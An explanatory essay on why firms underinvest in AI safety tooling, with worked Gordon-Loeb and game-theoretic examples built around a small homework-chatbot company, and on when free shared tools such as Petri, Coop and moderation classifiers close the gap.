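# Why firms underinvest in AI safety tooling and when free shared infrastructure fixes it

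## What is AI safety tooling, and who pays for it?

AI safety tooling is the software, data and services that firms use to test AI systems, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor them in use, and share warnings about their misuse. Some companies sell these tools, and firms that train AI models build some themselves. Governments and nonprofits also make tools and give them away. The term excludes training a model to decline dangerous requests, although this training and the tools serve overlapping purposes.

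The firm that pays for a safety tool is often not the party that the tool protects. Suppose five people run a company that sells a homework chatbot to schools. Pupils type questions or upload photos of worksheets at any hour, and the chatbot answers. The company rents the model behind the chatbot from a provider, a firm that trains a general AI model and sells or gives others access to it. That makes the company a deployer, a firm that builds a product on a provider's model. Nobody on its staff works on safety full time.

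### Four kinds of tool

Before the chatbot goes live, the company would want to know how it behaves with a pupil who is upset or trying to trick it, and a test suite can help it find out. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched a free one called Petri in October 2025. Petri uses three AI models, whose roles are described in its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The target is the model under test. The auditor plays the user. It makes up a person and a situation from a short written instruction, holds a conversation with the target, and goes back to try another approach when the target resists. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour, with reasons. Petri comes with more than 170 instructions, including one on flattery towards a user in a manic episode.

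Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other firms would trust its results as neutral. An add-on now runs the tests with a deployed model's real instructions and surrounding software. This matters to the homework company because it wrote the instructions itself. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends comparing one run with another and putting less weight on the absolute scores, since the judge is not perfectly calibrated. The company could learn that the chatbot behaves worse with this month's instructions than with last month's, but a low score for bad behaviour would not show that it is safe for a fourteen-year-old. For narrower questions, the company could use the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the free framework on which Petri is built. A developer supplies labelled examples, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a method of scoring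 the answers.

Once pupils are using the chatbot, the homework company can add a guardrail, a filter or rule that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Many guardrails rely on a content classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as self-harm or harassment. Traditional classifiers learn their categories from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead use a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The developer supplies the policy and the message, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The homework company could write a page on when a question about medicines is chemistry and when it is a warning sign, then revise that page without retraining anything. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. It also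 found the reasoning approach slow and expensive, so it runs small, fast classifiers first and uses its own internal version only on the content they flag.

After a filter blocks a message, someone still has to decide what to do about the pupil who wrote it. Firms handle this with monitoring tools, which look for patterns in activity, and review consoles, which show flagged cases to a person. *Coop 1.0* describes a free review console from Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit. Coop routes a flagged item to a reviewer, shows the context, records the decision and enforces it. It can also report child sexual abuse material directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. A companion tool called Osprey monitors activity by applying rules to events as they happen. ROOST lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix among Osprey's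 users.

Many threats are already known to someone, and a shared list lets one organisation's discovery protect the rest. A blocklist holds addresses, accounts or items known to be harmful. A hash list is a blocklist of digital fingerprints of known harmful images or files. When a pupil uploads a photograph, software computes its fingerprint and checks it against the list, so the company never has to hold the original harmful images. This catches only what someone has already found and reported. According to ROOST, Coop has had a connection for hash matching since its first version. A general classifier can't replace a hash list for detecting known child abuse material, which OpenAI tells developers never to submit to its moderation model.

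### Who can act, and who gets hurt

The provider has the first chance to make the chatbot safer, by training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering traffic on its own machines. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models sold through an API (a way for one program to call another) come with some built-in protection, such as filters on inputs and outputs. A company that downloads an open model more often has to add its own protection.

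A hosting platform may sit between the provider and the deployer. This is a cloud company that runs the model on its computers and charges for the use, and it can offer filters too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on controls that apply while a model is running, cites Google Cloud's instructions for configuring these filters. Neither the provider nor the host can easily tell that the person typing is a child working on an essay, but the deployer can. François and colleagues write that developers in the deployer's position are often the final link in turning safety policy into practice.

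The deployer can intervene at many points. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list inspecting inputs for signs of attack, filtering outputs, logging, flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025), from Oak National Academy in the UK, describes one deployer's safeguards for an AI tool for teachers: carefully written instructions to the model, checks for hostile inputs, a separate AI agent that assesses outputs against safety categories, and encouragement to teachers to review the material before it reaches a classroom. The homework chatbot could copy most of these safeguards, but it talks directly to pupils at any hour, so a human can review a conversation only after it has happened.

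If nobody adds safety tooling, the losses fall on different parties. If a pupil gets the chatbot to write obscene limericks about the headteacher, the company may lose a contract. If a pupil asks how to stop eating and the chatbot gives her a plan, she bears the harm herself, and the company may never hear of it. If a pupil has the chatbot write forty cruel messages in the voices of a classmate's friends, the harm falls on a child who never used the product, and whose family has no contract with the company and may well not know it exists.

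### Why sensible firms spend too little

Economists of cybersecurity came to this problem first, because computer systems kept failing in ways that engineering alone did not explain. Cash machine fraud was an early clue. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls puzzling over this until May 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested over dinner that banks with the law on their side had grown careless. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson gave the general rule that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security*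 (2006) that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. The British banks' experience also shows that the size of a safety budget can be a misleading measure of safety.

The forty messages are an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Varian's example, which Anderson repeats, was antivirus software. A computer owner might happily pay $100 to protect the machine, but not $1 to stop it from taking part in an attack on Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, the homework company will pay to keep strangers from hijacking the chatbot and running up its bill with the provider, because the company has to pay that bill. But it has less reason to pay for a filter that would stop the cruel messages. Suppose the filter costs $5,000 a year and would prevent $20,000 of harm, including $2,000 in contracts the company would otherwise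 lose. Without the filter, the company is $3,000 better off, but everyone taken together is $15,000 worse off. Formal models of spending analyze this gap more carefully.

Concern for reputation closes part of the gap. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is still unsettled, fear of reputational damage is often a key motive for adding safeguards. That fear is a weak motive to prevent harms that nobody traces back to the firm. Even when a harm is traced, others can bear most of the cost. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. The breach was publicly tied to Equifax, but Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, counts it as a case in which the firm did not bear the full cost, because individuals, other institutions and the US government were all exposed to the consequences.

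Benefits spill over as well. Say the company spends two weeks writing 200 test questions that reliably expose bad advice about eating. A public good is something that one user can use without leaving less for others, and from which users cannot easily be shut out. The questions meet the first condition, since a rival can run them without using them up. They also meet the second if the company posts them on the web, but if it sells them by subscription, they become what economists call a club good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, places academic journals in the same category. Moore points out that the supplier of security software, too, often decides who is shut out. Microsoft once kept security updates from people with unlicensed copies of its software, and later gave them to everybody.

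Posting the questions would help every competitor that sells to schools, but the company would pay the whole cost. It is therefore tempted to wait for somebody else's questions, or to check uploads against a shared list without ever reporting a new item to it. This is free-riding, benefiting from a shared defence without contributing to it. Blomquist and colleagues expect free-riding to hold down spending on AI safety generally, because a firm pays all the costs of its safety work but cannot capture all the benefits. Their argument is theoretical, and it cannot be a complete explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released tools that their rivals may use, and firms that give tools away have their own motives for doing so.

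Limited liability adds a different problem because a firm can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it causes. If the homework company has $150,000 and a court awards an injured family $3 million, the company pays what it has and closes. The family normally can't collect the rest from the founders' own savings. A precaution that would have cut the harm from $3 million to $1 million is therefore worth nothing to the owners, who lose $150,000 either way. A big provider has more to lose, so it has more reason to reduce the harm. Firms of any size can also try to push losses onto customers through contracts and legal rules, which Anderson called "liability dumping". Anderson and Moore judged in 2006 that software vendors had done this with most of their risks.

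### What a free tool still costs

Code and lists cost almost nothing to copy. Anderson noted that the first copy of a software package may cost millions, while the next costs close to zero. Free tools are therefore an appealing cure for underinvestment, because once somebody pays for the first copy, every small developer (a deployer or model builder with few staff and usually no dedicated safety team) can get one for free.

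Staff time and computing can't be copied the way software can. Someone at the homework company has to install the review console and read what arrives in it. A full default run of Petri involves more than 170 conversations of up to 30 turns each, or more than 5,000 turns if they all reach the limit. Meridian Labs says a run typically takes a few hours and requires "a non-trivial API spend", which covers the use of three models. It also warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, which is a risk for a firm whose only product runs on such an account. A guardrail uses computing for as long as the product is live. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing.

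How much of this falls on the user depends on what "free" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

| What is free | Example | What the user gets | What the user still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Coop, Osprey, Inspect | A program that anyone may run, read and change | Computers, installation, upkeep |
| Open model weights | gpt-oss-safeguard | The numbers that make up a trained model | Powerful chips, a written policy, engineering |
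| A hosted service at no charge | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Verdicts from a model on the supplier's machines | Code to send content and act on the result |
| A free tier of a paid product | A basic plan with a cap on use | Limited use or fewer features | Money, once its needs outgrow the plan |

Open weights are not the same as open-source code. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot see how it was made. Free weights also don't include the hardware to run them. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss-safeguard through its own API, and the larger version needs an H100, a specialised data-centre chip that a five-person company would probably have to rent. The company can, however, keep using a safety filter that its product depends on, because nobody can recall weights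 after release. The same permanence is a worry when a model is dangerous.

A hosted service is much less work for its user. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks text and images, though not audio, and OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* confirms that API customers pay nothing for it. But it overlaps with the last row of the table, because OpenAI limits accounts on its lowest, free tier to 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day, and raises the limits for customers who spend more. If the chatbot sends each question and each answer for a separate check, 5,000 requests cover 2,500 exchanges, which a few hundred busy pupils could use up in an evening. Anderson described this commercial pattern in 2001, in which companies give away a basic version and sell a better one by subscription, and the basic version is often the same program with some features switched off.

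Even with open-source code, the saving depends on who adopts it. ROOST reports that one organisation with tens of millions of users estimates that moving to its own installation of Coop will cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%. The homework company currently spends nothing on review tools, so it has no such budget to cut. Coop would add work for its engineers, and if the company also adopted Osprey, they would have to learn a rule language that ROOST itself says "has a learning curve for a new team".

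## How much will a profit-seeking firm spend on safety?

A profit-seeking firm keeps buying protection as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected losses. Gordon and Loeb (2002) built a model around this rule in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They had in mind a company guarding a customer list or a website, but point out that the model can also inform the protection of other assets. It fits the homework company if a pupil's attempt to get something harmful out of the chatbot replaces a hacker's attempt to break in.

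### The Gordon–Loeb model

In Gordon and Loeb's model, vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on protection. L is the firm's loss from a successful attempt, multiplied by the probability that anybody tries. For the chatbot, L is just the loss, because some pupil is certain to try over a school year. The firm spends z dollars on protection, and S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt still succeeds afterwards. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers this remaining risk by less than the one before, and that no finite sum removes it entirely.

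With no spending, the firm expects to lose vL. Its net benefit from spending z is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and z is what the spending costs. The net benefit is largest when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S′(z) is the rate at which the remaining risk changes as spending rises, this condition is

−S′(z) × L = 1

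Past that point the firm would be paying a dollar to save 99 cents.

To get an amount in dollars, the model needs a particular curve for S. A simple one is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. Its slope is −av/(az + 1)², so the condition becomes (az + 1)² = avL, and the best spending is

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar fails to pay for itself and the firm spends nothing.

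Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves. The first generalises the one above to S = v/(az + 1)ᵇ, with b at least 1. The second is S = vᵃᶻ⁺¹. For both, they proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss vL, where e is about 2.718. The proof is shorter for the second family. Solving the condition gives the best spending as a share of expected loss, (ln x)/x, where x is −avL ln v. This share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e. At that point, the spending has removed 63% of the risk, and one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of the remaining loss. For the first family, the largest possible share is (b/(b + 1))ᵇ⁺¹, which is 25% when b is 1, about 30% when b is 2, and approaches 1/e as b grows.

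In the second family, with a at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, the firm spends nothing when v is below about 0.1, because it is already fairly safe. It also spends nothing when v is above about 0.7, because protection has become too expensive for what it achieves. A company whose chatbot almost any pupil can talk into misbehaving might therefore spend nothing on protecting it, for purely financial reasons.

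The 37% limit depends on these curves. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds for every curve that meets their assumptions, and they assumed that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost. Safety tools often can't be bought that way. If a single filter costs $390,000 and removes all of a $400,000 expected loss, the firm should buy it, even though it would spend 97.5% of the expected loss. The model also excludes catastrophic losses, for which a firm would not consider only averages, so it is of little use for the worst harms that people fear from AI. It also assumes that the firm knows v, L and the curve. Gordon and Loeb offered the model as guidance for managers and left it to later researchers to check whether firms behave this way.

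### Three firms and a free tool

Suppose v is 0.4, a is 0.00001, and S follows the curve v/(az + 1). A firm that stands to lose $1 million has an expected loss of $400,000. For this firm, avL is 4 and its square root is 2, so the best spending level is $100,000, which halves the risk to 0.2. This spending is 25% of the expected loss, the largest share worth spending under this curve.

If the incident does $4 million of harm in total, the firm still bears $1 million, and pupils, families and schools bear the other $3 million. In 2015 the two economists, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to such cases in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* by adding other people's losses to L. With L at $4 million, avL is 16, its square root is 4, and the best spending is $300,000. They also found that counting other people's losses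 raises the best spending by no more than 37% of what those people expect to lose. Here the pupils, families and schools expect to lose $1.2 million, so the limit is about $441,000, and the actual increase is $200,000.

| Loss that the spender counts | Best spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (all that a small firm owns) | $0 | 0.4 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
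| $1 million (the larger firm's own loss) | $100,000 | 0.2 | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| $4 million (everyone's loss) | $300,000 | 0.1 | $400,000 | $700,000 |

Because the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, it spends only a third of the amount that would be best for everyone combined, which results in a total loss of $200,000 compared with spending that amount.

The small firm in the top row does much worse because limited liability caps its loss at $250,000, which makes avL exactly 1. Its first dollar of protection would prevent $16 of expected harm but save the firm only $1. The second dollar would save the firm slightly less than $1, so it spends nothing.

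The exact zero comes from assuming that the safety budget is separate from the money at risk. If the firm pays for protection out of the same $250,000, each dollar it spends is one it might have lost anyway, so it would spend about $18,000 and cut the risk from 0.40 to 0.34. The homework company, with its $150,000, would still spend nothing.

Suppose a free tool halves v, from 0.4 to 0.2. It prevents $50,000 of expected loss for the small firm (0.2 times $250,000), so the firm will adopt it only if integration costs less than that, counting staff time, computing, delay and wrongly blocked content. The total gain to everyone, including the firm, is $800,000 before subtracting the integration cost. If integration costs between $50,000 and $800,000, the firm turns down a free tool that it ought to install. How often this happens depends on what integration costs small developers.

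The firm with $1 million at stake would accept higher integration costs than the small firm, up to about $117,000, but the public gains less when it installs the tool. Once the tool has brought v down to 0.2, the firm's own best spending falls from $100,000 to about $41,000, so the risk ends up at 0.14 instead of the 0.10 it would have reached if the firm had kept its old budget. Economists call this crowding out, when a free supply replaces spending that firms would otherwise have made. The total gain is about $293,000 before integration costs, much less than the $800,000 from the small firm. In this example, the tool does the most good at the firm that was spending nothing, which also has the weakest reason to install it.

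### What incidents cost the firms that have them

The example's losses are large compared with those researchers have found at ordinary companies. In *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of RAND analysed a private dataset of 12,000 cyber incidents. He found that a typical breach cost a company about $200,000 and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. With v and a as above, a firm facing a $200,000 loss would spend nothing. Romanosky counted the firm's own costs, such as investigating the breach, notifying customers and dealing with legal action, so his figure is close to the private L in the model and leaves out much of what the victims lost. He concluded that businesses had no strong incentive to spend more, but added that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing".

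The $200,000 is a median, but L depends on the average, which a few enormous breaches would raise a great deal while barely changing the median. eWeek compared Romanosky's figure with $5.5 million from the Ponemon Institute and $150 million from Deloitte, which tried to include costs such as lost customers and brand damage.

More recent evidence suggests that the costs also last. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched 338 incidents at US public companies with similar companies that had no incident, then compared their quarterly accounts. Two quarters after an incident, selling and administrative costs and liabilities were both about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. Ransomware, which stops a firm's own work, cut operating income in the third and fourth quarters after the attack. Data breaches,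 which expose other people's information, raised liabilities and investment but caused no lasting fall in operating income. This is roughly what one would expect if outsiders bear much of the cost of a breach, although the study measured only the effects on the companies.

The largest figures for AI come from surveys. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) describes a survey by the consultancy EY of 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. EY found that 99% of the companies had lost money to AI-related risks and estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. That is less than half a percent of annual sales even for the smallest company that qualified, close to Romanosky's result for cyber incidents.

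EY counted a wide range of problems as AI risks. The most common were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%) (Insurance Journal, 2025). A guardrail might catch a biased output, but it would not help a company meet a sustainability target. Another EY article, *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?*, puts the average loss at $4.9 million, which includes money spent on pilot projects that never grew. These totals therefore overstate what safety tooling could save a company, and they leave out any losses to its customers and bystanders.

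An Infosys survey of 1,500 senior executives found smaller losses. CIO Dive reports that 95% had at least one "problematic incident" with AI, and that the average company lost about $800,000 over two years. On average, the executives thought they were investing too little in responsible AI. EY and Infosys both sell services to companies adopting AI, so they have a financial interest in the results.

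The IBM-sponsored *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches cost $4.99 million on average, and those in which the attackers used AI cost about $6 million. Most of these AI-assisted attacks involved deepfakes or AI-written malware, so better tests and filters on the victim's own AI products would not have stopped them. Safety tooling is more relevant to breaches aimed at an organisation's own AI models or applications, which over 20% of the sample reported. In one such attack, model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to recover information from its training data. These attacks cost an average of $6 million. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so these figures show the size of a loss but not its probability.

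Insurance claims are stronger evidence than survey answers, and so far they show much less harm from AI. In Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026), the insurer Resilience reports that it could trace none of its cyber losses in the first half of 2026 to attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads). Its average claim was about $470,000, from clients whose revenue averages $2.04 billion. Resilience expects AI claims to appear. Cyber claims also leave out some harms, since a family suing over a chatbot's advice would be making a different kind of claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes data on the cost of AI incidents as scarce but growing quickly.

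Most of this evidence concerns large companies. EY excluded companies with sales below $1 billion, and Mutallimov and colleagues could study only firms that publish accounts. The five people behind the homework chatbot have almost no evidence to use when they estimate L.

Firms would have just as much trouble estimating how much a given budget lowers the risk. Gandal, Moore and colleagues explain in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms often invest after a breach, so the data tend to show that firms with more protection suffer more attacks. To separate cause from effect in their study of Israeli firms, they had to use an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a firm's precautions without otherwise affecting the attacks it suffers.

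### Is the gap a market failure?

Many policy analysts infer directly from externalities that firms underinvest. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) states that externalities may lead firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company whose weak security allowed a ransomware attack in 2021 to disrupt supplies for millions of people.

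In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a Mercatus Center working paper, Dourado (2012) calls this inference "a colossal error". He says a market fails when people do not make a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. An externality alone does not meet that definition. The worked example supports him on one point, that harm to outsiders does not prove a firm spent too little. When the firm spends the full $300,000, a 10% risk remains and outsiders' expected loss is still $300,000, but removing more of that risk would cost more than it saved.

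Dourado's main argument about infrastructure is that once a firm has protected itself, there may be no further precautions worth taking for outsiders' sake. A bank that buys every sensible protection for itself also protects its neighbours, and more protection might not help them. The argument doesn't apply to the example, because at $100,000 of spending the next dollar would save the firm $1 and outsiders $3. But that result depends on the curve being smooth, so that extra spending always helps a little. If the firm had already bought the only filter that works, outsiders would still suffer harm, but no further spending would be worthwhile. Dourado therefore asks for examples of specific, cost-effective precautions that firms are neglecting.

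He also relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can resolve an externality by bargaining when rights are clear and bargaining costs are low. When Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and apple farmers, he found that the farmers routinely paid for pollination. Economists had used the two groups as a textbook example of market failure, since bees pollinate orchards and orchards feed bees. The larger firm in the example could make a similar bargain. Increasing its protection from $100,000 to $300,000 would leave it $100,000 worse off, after counting the reduction in its own expected loss, and outsiders $300,000 better off. Both would gain if outsiders paid the firm any amount between those two sums to do it.

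A school could make that bargain by paying more for a chatbot with a better filter. But if the $3 million of possible harm is spread over 3,000 people, each would gain $100 from the bargain, and most of them have never heard of the company. The child who receives forty cruel messages is in this position.

Dourado answers that markets find ways around difficult bargaining. A bar owner, for example, chooses a smoking policy for both smokers and nonsmokers, because both are customers and the owner profits from pleasing them. A school is in a similar position if the bully and the victim are both its pupils. It then has a reason to demand a filter against cruel messages, if it can tell whether the filter works. If the victim goes to another school, nobody in the transaction represents her. Model providers might also impose safeguards on the deployers who rent from them, which is a question for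 economic models of the AI supply chain.

Firms sometimes police each other without contracts. Dourado's *Internet Security without Law* describes how security staff at internet service providers ask their counterparts at other providers to deal with infected machines, and expect to return the favour. Other networks may blacklist a provider that ignores these requests, and its staff then have to spend time getting it off the blacklists. Dourado argues that these informal institutions set rules, punish violations and provide redress, as a legal system does. They work because the same providers deal with each other year after year and can monitor and punish one another. This kind of pressure is harder to apply to a five-person company, which may close next year and which the families it might harm cannot cut off from a network.

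Entrepreneurs have also started selling insurance for AI risks. Two specialists, Armilla and AIUC, launched in 2025, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, and finds that some insurers now cover AI losses explicitly while others are excluding them. Romanosky had hoped that insurers would charge less to firms that took precautions. But a policy covers only losses that would otherwise fall on the firm. A discount would therefore reward the firm with $1 million at stake for spending the $100,000 it would spend anyway, and would give it no reason to count the other $3 million of harm. The small firm, which owns $250,000, could not afford full cover. Even after $300,000 of protection, a fair premium for $4 million of harm would be $400,000.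 A school might require insurance before buying, but the company would then have to raise its prices or give up the contract.

Limited liability is the hardest problem for the sceptical case. Dourado quotes the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, who say that one condition for private contracts to allocate responsibility well is that those who cause harm have enough assets to pay for it. The larger firm may meet this condition, and if a court made it pay for all $4 million of harm, it would choose to spend $300,000 on safety. The small firm cannot meet the condition, whatever the law or the contract requires.

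The sceptics have a stronger case when they question whether incentives are the main obstacle. Dourado suggests that if firms do spend too little on security, it is probably because they don't know which further precautions are worth buying. EY's survey gives this some support. According to Insurance Journal, only 12% of senior executives correctly matched five AI risks with the right controls, and chief risk officers did slightly worse. But ignorance cannot explain every neglected precaution. Risk & Insurance reports Resilience's view that companies are too slow to adopt existing fixes for the known software flaws behind some of its insurance claims. This is closer to the evidence Dourado wanted, though Resilience does not show that each fix would have been worth its cost.

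The two explanations call for different remedies. Dourado warns that a subsidy for security spending would mostly lead firms to relabel existing staff as security personnel, and that a regulator who doesn't know which precautions are worthwhile cannot sensibly require them. A free tool with good default settings could help a firm that doesn't know what to buy, because the tool's developers have already made many of those choices. It would help the small firm in the example less, since that firm could know exactly what the tool does and still refuse to spend more than $50,000 installing it.

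## When does one firm's safety depend on what other firms do?

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm's risk depends only on its own spending, but other firms' spending often matters too. A pupil who can't get one chatbot to write cruel messages can try another, and a company that checks uploads against a shared list relies on whoever reported the items on it. So how much protection is worth buying depends on what a firm expects other firms to do.

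### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in 1983 that individual efforts can combine into a shared defence in different ways. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies three of them to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. In the "total effort" case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, like a wall whose strength depends on all its builders. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on the smallest contribution, because attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point. In the "best shot" case, it depends on the largest contribution, as in a city with several walls where only the highest one matters.

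In Varian's model, firm i gains vᵢ if the shared defence holds, and each unit of its effort xᵢ costs cᵢ. Its expected payoff is

P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P(F) is the probability that the defence holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the firms' efforts. As in Gordon and Loeb's model, each firm counts only its own costs and benefits. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm would gain by changing its own effort while the rest kept theirs the same.

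Suppose a smaller firm would lose $90,000 if the defence failed, and a larger firm would lose $160,000. Each unit of effort costs $10,000, and the probability of failure is 1/(1 + F), where F is the number of units bought. If each firm were on its own, the smaller would spend $20,000 and the larger $30,000.

| Case | Who contributes | Equilibrium spending | Chance of failure | Best spending for both together | Chance of failure |
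|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The larger firm | $30,000 | 25% | $40,000 in total | 20% |
| Weakest link | Both, equally | $0 to $20,000 each | 33% at best | About $25,000 each | 28% |
| Best shot | One firm | $30,000 (or $20,000) | 25% (or 33%) | $40,000 by one firm | 20% |

When safety depends on total effort, the smaller firm free-rides completely, because once the larger firm has spent $30,000, another dollar would save the smaller firm only 56 cents. The shortfall grows with the number of firms. A hundred firms with $160,000 each at stake would still spend only $30,000 between them, although $390,000 would be best. The firm that does the work is the one with the most to gain relative to its cost, which may not be the firm that could do it most cheaply.

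The outcome also depends on which firm acts first. If the larger firm can commit first to spending nothing, the smaller firm will pay $20,000 to protect itself, and the larger firm will be better off despite the higher risk. Varian concludes that security is greatest when the firm with less to gain relative to its cost moves first.

Free-riding is harder under weakest link, because a firm that does less than the others lowers its own protection. Neither firm gains by doing more than the other, so any equal amount up to $20,000 is stable, including zero. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), which corrects a diagram in the original paper, puts the equilibrium at the top of this range, the most that the less willing firm would contribute. Varian gives two reasons to expect this result: both firms prefer it to the lower amounts, and it is the only equilibrium if they choose one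 after the other. With identical firms, it is also the best outcome for the group, however many there are. When costs differ, however, each new firm may be less willing to contribute than all the existing ones, so larger groups tend to be less safe.

Under best shot, only the best effort counts, and any lesser effort is wasted. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the firm that has the most to gain doing everything. But the example also has an equilibrium in which the smaller firm does everything. If the smaller firm has built a $20,000 defence, the larger firm would have to spend $30,000 on a better one, which would save it only about $13,000, so it uses the smaller firm's. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, found the same possibility in a group of attackers where only the best single effort counts: those who value success most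 may leave all the work to someone who values it less. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a related game in which a system is safe if either of two measures works. Either player can end up providing all the protection in that game when the stakes are high enough.

### When harm spreads from one firm to another

Firms with separate defences can still endanger each other. In 1988, a bomb in a bag checked in at Malta destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bag had changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) asks whether an airline would pay to screen its own passengers' bags when other airlines might pass it a bomb anyway.

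In their model, p is the probability that an unprotected firm causes a loss to itself, and q is the probability that it passes one to the other firm. L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of protection. Protection removes a firm's own risk completely but does nothing about harm coming from the other firm. Let p be 0.2, q be 0.25, L be 1,000 and c be 180. Each firm's expected cost is then:

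| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | 180 | 180 + 250 = 430 |
| This firm does not invest | 200 | 200 + (0.8 × 250) = 400 |

If the other firm invests, paying 180 removes an expected loss of 200, so investing is worthwhile. If the other firm doesn't invest, the same protection is worth only 150, so the firm does better without it. The protection is worth less because the model assumes the loss can happen only once. A quarter of the time, the other firm would have brought down the plane anyway, and screening your own bags would have achieved nothing. In general, investing is worthwhile if it costs less than pL when the other firm invests, or less than pL(1 − q) when it doesn't, where p is the chance that the firm's own lapse causes the loss, L is the size of the loss, and q is the chance that the other firm's lapse causes it.

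Both investing and neither investing are therefore stable, although the total expected cost is 360 if both invest and 800 if neither does. Economists call this a coordination problem, because each firm would invest if it could count on the other to do so. It exists only when c is between 150 and 200. Between 200 and 400, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, because neither will invest even if the other does, although both would be better off if both did. In Kunreuther and Heal's own example, where q is 0.1, the coordination problem exists only for costs between 180 and 200.

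Now suppose a subsidy cuts one firm's cost from 180 to 140, perhaps by giving it a tool that it still has to install. Since 140 is below 150, that firm invests whatever the other does. The other firm then faces no outside risk, so protection is worth 200 to it, and it pays the full price of 180. This is tipping, where a change by one firm moves the whole group from one equilibrium to another. The subsidy of 40 cuts the total expected cost, including the subsidy, from 800 to 360. It might not have to last, because once the other firm has invested, the first would also choose to pay 180.

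Tipping works only on firms that would invest if every other firm were safe. If limited liability caps the second firm's loss at 800, protection is worth at most 160 to it, so it will not pay 180 no matter what the first firm does.

Some firms have more influence than others over whether the rest invest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example of two airlines that could each buy protection for 85. While a third airline that spreads more risk remains unprotected, protection is worth at most 75 to each of them. Once the third airline invests, protection is worth at least 90, so both invest too. In other cases, one firm's investment leads a second to invest, and together they lead a third to do the same (cascading). If each firm's harm is equally likely to reach any of the others, the smallest group that can get the rest to invest consists of the firms that spread the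 most expected harm. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that this group is also the cheapest one to use. An industry association could get its members to invest without a subsidy by requiring them to do so and refusing to do business with firms that don't.

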